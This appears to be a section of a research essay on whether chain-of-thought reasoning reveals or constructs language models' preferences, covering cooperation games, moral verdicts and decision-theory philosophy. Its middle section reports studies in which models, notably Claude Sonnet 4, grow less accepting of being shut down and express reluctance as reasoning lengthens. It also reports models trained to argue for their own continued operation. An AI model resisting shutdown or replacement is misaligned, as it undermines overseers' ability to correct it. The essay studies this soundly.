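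But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of a single model, o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort average comes from a single run of the game, in which about two-thirds of the contributions were 15 tokens or more and most of the rest were 5 or fewer. The increase is therefore uncertain, but it does not support the idea that more reasoning makes a model more selfish.

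The models' explanations also show why low contributions needn't reveal a different desire. In one example, o1-mini, which had joined the group without sanctions, wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed everything to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", and thought this might influence how others rewarded it. If we take both explanations at face value, the two models wanted the same thing but differed in what they believed would achieve it. This doesn't hold for all the explanations, since models whose cooperation grew over the game appealed to the good of the group far more often than those whose cooperation collapsed.

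### Cooperation in newer models

Studies from 2026 do not find the same general decline in cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in 43–57% of rounds on average, while the newer reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52–57%.

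The models also played a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other player does, and both do best if both cooperate. A model that wanted points for itself, for its partner or for both should always cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and sometimes explained that they were matching an opponent who had defected. The newer models cooperated every time. This is good evidence that the older models often missed the consequences of their choices, and therefore that their choices in such games are a poor guide to what they want.

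The comparison between newer and older models is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. The newer models differ in training and size, and they had to explain every decision, while the older models did so only in separate runs. The newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game when de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking, so part of the improvement may come from training.

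The last round of the prisoner's dilemma is more revealing, because defecting then earns more and the opponent can't retaliate. Against generous opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3's choice depended on the opponent's reputation and facial expressions. All three had reliably picked the more profitable option in the harmony game, so it is less likely that they differed here because a model overlooked a consequence of its choice. They may have differed because they give weight to different things.

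*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes two closer comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 39.3% and 39.8%. Across 25 models, a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. However, models without thinking could still write visible text while deciding, so these comparisons don't test reasoning against an immediate answer. GPT-4o's large fall came from adding visible steps of this kind.

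Defection can also depend on what a model believes about the other player. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. But six of the nine models switched to full cooperation when the prompt described the other player as similar enough to them. The switch happened somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity.

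A player who cares only about points could behave this way if it treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Let q be the probability that the two choices match. With Li and Shirado's payoffs, giving earns 200q points on average and keeping earns 300 − 200q, so giving is better when q is above 0.75. The models' payoffs and similarity scores may not have been equivalent to these, but the example shows that we can't tell how much a model cares about its partner just from whether it defected or cooperated. Higher reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to the paper's own formal account, as we would expect if reasoning helped them work out the consequences.

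### Questions about being switched off

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, Survival Instinct, they asked models how they feel about being shut down. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must choose between "I am okay with that" and "I am not okay with that".

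The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For OpenAI's o3, which can't run without reasoning, the share rose from 72% at the low reasoning setting to 76% at the high one. DeepSeek-R1's share stayed at 71–72%. Each comparison varies the reasoning budget within a single model, so differences in training can't explain Sonnet 4's change. But Gema and colleagues raised the budget partly by adding phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink" to the prompt, and that wording may itself have affected the answers.

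The result may also be unusual. Gema and colleagues examined 15 safety-related tasks and chose this one for analysis because its trends were clear. Trends on most of the others were flat or noisy. On this task, only Sonnet 4 consistently became less accepting of shutdown as it reasoned for longer. Since 47% is close to half, its answers at the largest budget don't show a general preference for survival. Sonnet 4 may have rejected shutdown consistently on some questions, or wavered on many, as it did in the example from Hägele and colleagues.

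The content of the answers did change with more reasoning. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing but discussed it in practical terms, such as whether a system still provided value. With 16,384 tokens, it described reluctance and concern about losing the ability to interact and help, often adding that these feelings might only be simulated.

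The reasoning may have brought in the fact that an unplugged model can't help anyone. Stating that fact in the prompt with reasoning off would test this explanation. If Sonnet 4 still accepted shutdown 60% of the time, the missing fact wouldn't explain the change, and the model might instead have given more weight to its own continuation when it reasoned.

It might also have formed a new belief about itself. In the unplugging example, Sonnet 4 wrote that it seemed to find a "subtle reluctance" when it examined its response, and that choosing "not okay" would convey this honestly. On that account, the choice reflects a wish to answer truthfully and a belief about its own feelings that may be false. The stated-fact test doesn't help much here, because telling a model that it feels reluctant would practically tell it which answer to give.

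Another of the paper's tasks shows that longer reasoning can change how much weight a model gives to facts it already has. The models had to predict students' grades from details in the prompt, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. The task tested predictions, not preferences, but the result makes it plausible that reasoning could also change how a model weighs considerations when making a choice.

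### Moral judgments

Moral verdicts seem to change much less. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, running each scenario three times at each of two thinking settings. The majority verdict changed between settings in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes may be noise, because the three runs at a single setting disagreed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

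Models that reasoned at greater length didn't consistently change their verdicts more often. Qwen3.5 used 2,639 tokens of reasoning on average and changed its verdict most often, but GPT-5.5 changed more often with 84 tokens than Gemini did with 532. Claude used only 33, so we can't infer much about long reasoning from its stability.

On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 when they used thinking. We should expect some increase even if thinking had no effect, because Madur selected these scenarios for disagreement in the first set of answers. On the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, a dissenting verdict appeared in four when they used thinking.

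Most dilemmas of this kind already state the main consequences. The classic trolley problem, for example, specifies that diverting a runaway trolley will kill one worker and save five. A changed verdict is therefore more likely than a changed choice in a public goods game to reflect a change in how the model weighs the considerations, but Madur didn't analyze what the reasoning had added.

Rewording a question sometimes has the same effect as reasoning. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tests whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to do whatever produces the best overall outcome. In the trolley problem, all the reasoning models chose to divert the trolley. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, often refused or gave no clear answer to the original question, but it chose to divert the trolley almost every time in two other wordings. GPT-4o-mini,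 also not a reasoning model, always chose to divert it in the original wording. The reasoning models were more decisive, but the comparison gives no reason to think that reasoning made them care more about saving lives.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that six reasoning models appealed to consequences more often than their closest ordinary counterparts. But the ordinary models also reasoned before deciding, so the presence of reasoning alone can't explain the difference. The difference is also in the reasons the models gave, which may change even when their choices don't.

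*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which studied cases where models act against their own moral judgment, comes closest to a stated-fact test. Asking models to think about what was at stake reduced these violations by about 70% in Llama-3.1 and by a little over a quarter in OLMo-3, compared with a non-moral task of the same length. In OLMo-3, simply naming the relevant norm had about a third as much effect as deliberation, although the estimate ranges from 18% to 64%.

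The models could already express the judgment, and deliberation seems to have made it available when they acted, which is a form of integration. Naming the norm was enough to produce part of OLMo-3's change, so that part came from having the norm in view. The rest could come from giving the norm more weight or from working out how it applied to the case. OLMo-3 finished only 8% of its deliberations within the 512-token limit, so its figures mostly reflect the effect of interrupted reasoning.

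### Treating every prompt as a problem

Reasoning training rewards models for solving problems, and they may learn to treat any prompt as a problem to solve. A model that reads a public goods game as a puzzle about maximizing points could keep its points because it believes this is the correct answer, without caring about points in any other setting. We would then be wrong to call it greedy.

Gema and colleagues found that models misread simple questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One question they wrote mentioned the chance that two people "in a room" share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. When added distractions made the paradox harder to recognize, o3 answered more accurately.

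But this tendency can't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 runs with thinking on, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round when defecting would have earned it more. GPT-4o became less cooperative when Li and Shirado asked it for more reasoning steps, without further training. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several open models cooperated more than people do, even with neutral labels and instructions meant to discourage game-theoretic reasoning.

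An experimenter could test this explanation by telling the model that the game has no correct answer and that the points are not a score. If GPT-4o's contributions after reasoning returned to near 96%, its earlier choices would have reflected a belief about the task. If they stayed near 33%, that explanation would be less plausible.

### Defending a choice already made

A chain of thought might also rationalize a choice that the model has already made. Boppana and colleagues' probes show that a model's final answer can be predictable long before the text states it. The reasons a model gives can also be a poor guide to its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' moral explanations by how sophisticated they were and found that this didn't determine what the models chose. The dilemma mattered more. Nearly all the models broke a rule in the trolley problem, for instance, and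 nearly all followed one in a dilemma about a doctor.

In Madur's study, when the reasoning setting changed, the moral theory stated as the basis for a model's verdict changed in 9–19% of scenarios, more often than the verdict itself. This is consistent with rationalization, since different theories can support the same verdict. But the stated theory also varied among three identical runs in 4–22% of scenarios, so reasoning may have had little to do with the change.

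Reasoning can do more than rationalize a model's first choice. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o make a choice in the public goods game, then asked it to reflect on its answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. It became 57.7% less likely to contribute. The request may have suggested that the first answer was wrong, but the model still changed its choice instead of defending it. Rationalization also does not easily explain the comparison with a non-moral task in *Principled Under Pressure*, because the content of the deliberation affected what the models did.

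Rationalization could still occur within a single long chain. Sonnet 4 might settle on "not okay" in its first few lines and then spend thousands of tokens justifying it. Making the model answer partway through its reasoning, as Boppana and colleagues did, could test this. If the answers stopped changing after the first few lines, the long description of reluctance would be a justification for the choice rather than its cause.

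### Playing a character

Finally, a model may play the character that a scenario suggests. Stories about machines that fear being switched off are common, and a long chain of thought gives a model more room to write one. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while restrictive prompts reduced it in most. It attributes this to patterns in human writing about survival. The study varied the prompt rather than the amount of reasoning, but it shows that context can bring out such language.

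Sonnet 4's increasingly emotional answers and its doubts about whether its feelings were real both fit this explanation. But o3 and DeepSeek-R1 didn't move in the same direction, which we would not expect if the scenario alone determined the character. The models' training may have given them different characters to play. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned to argue for their own continued operation from single replies. They also did so in conversations of up to eight turns, across 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events.

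A trait that persists in this way is more than a response to one scenario. If it also predicted what a model did when nobody mentioned shutdown, we could reasonably attribute a desire, in the thin sense, to the model, even if the trait began as a character in its training data. Survival Instinct can't provide this evidence because it covers only what models say about shutdown. A better test would give Sonnet 4 a task that it could complete only by handing its work to a replacement, describe the handover as a routine technical step, and measure whether the model delayed or avoided the handover more often with a larger reasoning budget.

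## Whether deliberation uncovers a desire or makes one

A model may give its points to a common pool when it answers at once but keep them when it reasons first. The reasoning may have revealed what the model wanted all along, or it may have produced a new preference. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long disagreed about which of these happens when people change their minds after thinking, and their arguments suggest ways to test language models.

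### What one would want with full information

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. He uses the example to show that getting what we want can fail to benefit us. Many philosophers have therefore defined a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. This is a definition of her good, not of her present desires, but it offers one way to understand the claim that thinking can uncover what she really wants. Still, an additional fact doesn't always help. A purchaser who recalls that one supplier burns coal, but not that the other burns more, may end up further from the choice he would make if he knew everything.

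Richard Brandt's 1979 version relies on a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, and Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has a job offer in Los Angeles and would already prefer it except for one thing. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the job after cognitive psychotherapy.

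In his 1986 version, Peter Railton asks what a person, if fully informed, would want their actual, uninformed self to want. This can differ from what the informed person would want for themselves. A traveler who knew every street in a city would have no use for a map, but he would want his uninformed self to want one.

David Lewis gave a more general definition in *Dispositional theories of value*, where something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. Lewis took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes desires them without valuing them.

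All three versions assume there is a fact about what a person would want in the ideal conditions. Velleman objects that facts affect our desires only when we represent them in some way, and different representations of the same facts can affect us differently. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die. Asking the patient to picture the facts vividly doesn't settle whether to picture them as survivals or as deaths. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) also raises the problem of how to present the facts.

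Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls such accounts unworkable. One may have to live a life to know what it is like, so a fully informed person would need experience of every life open to him. The blogger Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, outlines the two ways Sobel considers for him to get it. In the serial version, the person lives one life after another and remembers them all. But someone who remembers a hundred lives of luxury can't experience luxury as a newcomer would, so he never learns what the newcomer's life is like. In the amnesia version, he forgets each life before starting the next. His judgments at different times may then conflict, and he needs some further way to decide which to trust. Sobel also argues, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value"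 as we do.

Gwern replies that the argument works only if the informed judge must be infallible, and no way of judging lives could meet that standard. A commenter on the same article suggests that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, we should conclude that neither life is better for that person. This seems right for attributed desires too. If equally well-informed deliberations end in different choices, the desire may not be settled on this question, even if it is settled on others.

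In *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati doubts that the informed adviser would speak for the person. In one of her examples, summarized by Norlin (1995), a person freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them, but if she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Rosati also doubts that the informed adviser is possible. To fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one, he would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

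Norlin points out that these objections apply only if full information means knowing everything there is to know. A more modest account could be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. That version also fits language models better, since a chain of thought mostly brings together facts the model already has.

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why ideal conditions should matter. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery would do no harm, because any reading would be correct. Likewise, good conditions for reflection matter only if there is something for reflection to get right. There may be such a thing when we attribute a desire. For example, the supplier model's quick choices among labeled suppliers may already fix w, the weight it gives to pollution, at 0.3 before it reasons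 about X. In that case, reasoning that led it to choose as if w were 0.6 would be a poor guide to what it had wanted, however well informed.

### Preferences made in answering

Deliberation may often have no existing desire to uncover. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, quotes a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire's view often fits preferences, especially when a decision is complex or unfamiliar. People form the preference when someone asks for it, and how they are asked affects which preference they form.

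His main evidence is the preference reversal. In 1973, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, for 12 chips | 1/12, for 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, for 79 chips | 10/12, for 5 chips | 9 chips |

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. If people were just reporting an existing preference, their choices and prices should have matched.

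Slovic attributes the reversals mainly to the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so naming a price draws attention to the amounts a person could win. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a restaurant dinner, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The casino bets had the same average gain, so a small influence could have changed the choice. But the method of asking can also matter when the options differ greatly. In a study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same options with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. The same problem could affect estimates of w. An experimenter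 might get one value by offering the supplier model a series of price gaps and another by asking it to name the largest gap it would accept.

The economist Charles Plott defended the opposite view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable and coherent preferences but don't always act on them. As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott thought that an unfamiliar task can bring out biases, and that people with enough incentive and experience overcome them and make choices that reflect what they wanted. In *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, Braga and Starmer (2005) consider a similar explanation, that preference reversals and other anomalies are errors people make when stating their preferences.

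In 1979, Plott and David Grether tried to discredit the research on preference reversals by using better incentives and controlling for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals remained. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, Sugden and his colleagues found that other departures from expected utility theory often persisted after people had repeated experience with real incentives.

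The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes and treated rational choices as needing no explanation. Kahneman compared this to studying illusions without studying normal sight. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. A coherent choice may likewise come from the same habits as an incoherent one, so coherence doesn't show that a choice expresses an underlying preference.

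Longer reasoning doesn't provide the kind of experience Plott had in mind. Van de Kuilen and Wakker found in 2006 that when people repeated a set of risky choices, their choices became more consistent with expected utility theory only if they learned the results. A model that reasons for longer before a single choice usually learns nothing about how the choice would turn out. Plott could therefore accept that the model's reasoning was unreliable and still argue that the model had preferences to discover.

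### What happens when people think longer

Several well-known experiments found that people who thought more judged worse and less consistently, the reverse of what we might expect if thinking uncovers what people want. In *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analyzed the reasons for their feelings agreed less with experts' ratings than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students evaluated college courses and then chose among them. Students who first analyzed their reasons or rated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

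The usual explanation is that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, which may not be what made them like the jam. But the experts' ratings measure how good the jams were by the experts' standards, not how much the students liked them. A student whose ratings moved away from the experts' could have been discovering that she had unusual tastes.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a changed attitude need not be a worse one, and they used a better standard, later satisfaction with the choice. Students chose an art poster to take home, and some of them first listed what they liked and disliked about each one. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others. This suggests that giving reasons had led them away from a more lasting preference.

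Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, measured consistency directly. In their first experiment, 32 students rated the attractiveness of Chinese characters, then rated eight of them again about 50 minutes later. Half were told to think hard and find clear reasons, and half to go with their first impression. On a 50-point scale, the deliberators' ratings changed by an average of 7.85 points and the others' by 5.83.

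The other four experiments varied the objects and the instructions:

| Students | What they rated | Average change between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | Paintings from a major museum and from a museum of bad art | 3.82 with deliberation, 3.09 without |
| 60 | Jellybean flavors | 4.72 with deliberation, 3.19 with first impressions, 3.44 with no instruction |
| 90 | Apartments with nine listed features | 6.60 with deliberation, 5.18 without |
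| 90 (the same students) | Apartments with three listed features | 4.54 with deliberation, 4.91 without |
| 93 | Chinese characters, all with deliberation | 5.61 judging symmetry only, 6.83 with no set features, 7.25 judging five features |

Deliberation didn't make the students better at telling the good paintings from the bad ones. Students given no instruction were about as consistent as those relying on first impressions, which suggests that deliberation reduced consistency. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis argue that deliberators weigh the features differently each time, which matters more when there are more features.

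These results don't show that the deliberators lacked stable tastes. A student might always like both symmetry and thick strokes but think of symmetry in the first session and strokes in the second. Her ratings would then vary because different features came to mind, just as a supplier model's choices vary when it recalls the coal in only some of its runs. The instruction to judge symmetry alone would make her more consistent because she would attend to the same feature each time.

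The evidence is also statistically weak. The p-value of a result is the probability of a difference at least that large if deliberation had no effect, and the main tests in the five experiments gave p-values between about 0.03 and 0.06. An experiment with an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05 would get one below 0.01 almost 60% of the time, so a run of five results this close to 0.05 is unusual. The deliberation was also brief, far short of the repeated and vivid attention to all the relevant facts that Brandt describes. In the first session of the first experiment, deliberators spent 4.6 seconds on each character, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others.

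Related research gives mixed support. Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, ran five experiments on choices between pairs of products and found that people who relied more on their emotions chose more consistently. This agrees with Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's result, though the method was different. Dijksterhuis also claimed that people make better complex decisions after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. Calvillo and Penaloza (2009), in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, failed to replicate that effect, as several other groups had. These failures are a reason for caution about the broader theory that thinking harms complex decisions, but they don't directly test whether deliberation makes ratings less consistent.

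### Why agreement between routes is not enough

If deliberation uncovers a desire, an agent with the same facts should reach the same decision regardless of details such as the wording of the question, the form of the answer, and the order in which considerations come up. It should also make the same choice when asked again later. If deliberation makes the desire, the decision should depend on those details even when the facts are the same.

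If the facts aren't provided first, the routes may disagree only because they brought up different facts, which would not be evidence that deliberation makes the desire. A delay can mislead in the opposite direction, because people may repeat an answer just because they remember it. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis therefore hid the scale's values and mixed in other characters to make it hard for students to recall their first ratings.

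But agreement between routes doesn't establish discovery either. Suppose that the supplier model's dispositions fix w before it reasons, and that v is the value we would infer from its choice after reasoning by a particular route r. We can write

v(r) = w + c + b(r),

where b(r) is the effect of that route and c is a bias that all the routes share. The difference between two routes is

v(1) − v(2) = b(1) − b(2).

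Comparing routes can't reveal c because it cancels out. If w is 0.1 and every chain of thought adds 0.2 by dwelling on corporate responsibility, all the routes will give 0.3.

In 1968, for example, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that the amounts of money at stake in a bet were the main influence on both the price people would pay for it and the price they would sell it for. A researcher who compared only these prices could have found that they agreed well and concluded that both revealed how much people wanted the bets. But people's choices between bets depended more on the probabilities, which showed a problem with that conclusion. Agreement between methods is therefore better evidence when the methods are likely to have different biases.

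Markets have a similar problem, and *Do markets reveal preferences - or shape them?* states the alternative to Plott's hypothesis in its title. If bidders adjust their bids toward the last price they saw, their bids will converge whatever they wanted at first. One group might settle around £5 and another around £15 for the same object because they started from different prices. A harsh penalty for inconsistency can also make people consistent without helping them discover how they ranked the options before.

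Kahneman proposed another standard, the person's own judgment about her conflicting answers. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman described asking people whether they would buy a theater ticket after losing one, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then changed their answer after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the cash first said they would buy a ticket and kept to that answer. Kahneman concluded that people found their answer to the cash question more representative of their "true self".

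Kahneman found no such asymmetry for other problems. When people realized that their answers had changed depending on whether a question described lives saved or lives lost, they didn't know what to think and favored neither answer. He stressed that both observations were informal. Sugden was more skeptical that people have stable views about which situations bring out their true selves, since those views might also depend on the situation in which someone asks.

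### Repeating a deliberation from the same start

A person who has deliberated can't return to her earlier state, so Nordgren and Dijksterhuis had to compare one group of students with another. A language model with fixed weights starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier answers, so an experimenter can have it approach the same question many times by different routes. The experimenter can also keep the first half of a chain of thought and rerun only the second half.

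Repeated runs thus resemble Sobel's amnesia version of full information, in which a person considers each life without remembering the others. They raise the same problem, because the runs may disagree and no single run shows which to trust. Putting all the chains of thought into one prompt and asking for a final choice would be more like the serial version. The model could then compare them, but their order might affect the result.

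The runs aren't independent, either, since they come from the same weights and may all share a bias. For example, when Llama reasoned about investments, its position bias was so strong that a thousand runs with the investments in the same order would mostly have agreed. But by the standard of rewording, its reasoning had not uncovered a preference between the investments, because swapping their order would have reversed its choice.

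Other results from language models show agreement among answers reached by the same kind of reasoning. The value preferences that Nair and Wang inferred from longer lists of arguments agreed better with each other, but they correlated only weakly with those implied by short decisions, much as the prices people put on options can conflict with their choices between them. GPT-4o's contributions in the public goods game had mostly stopped falling after five or six steps of reasoning, but they might have settled at a different level if the reasoning had started from what the other players stood to gain.

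Testing for delay is harder because nothing in the model changes between two conversations, so asking again after an hour is no different from asking again immediately. An experimenter could put a long unrelated task between two versions of a question in one conversation, but the first answer would still be in the context unless the software removed it.

With language models, an experimenter can test for a shared bias by giving a model a preference and checking whether reasoning recovers it. The two copies of Llama that Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned to have different levels of risk aversion would be suitable, because both chose accordingly when they answered with a single letter. An experimenter could let them reason before choosing, using both orders of the investments. If their estimated risk aversion stayed close to the trained values, reasoning would have preserved a known preference.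 If both copies moved to the same level in between, they would agree only because reasoning had pulled each of them away from its trained preference. That could happen because the training failed to carry over from single-letter answers to reasoned ones, so the experimenter should also test copies trained on reasoned choices.
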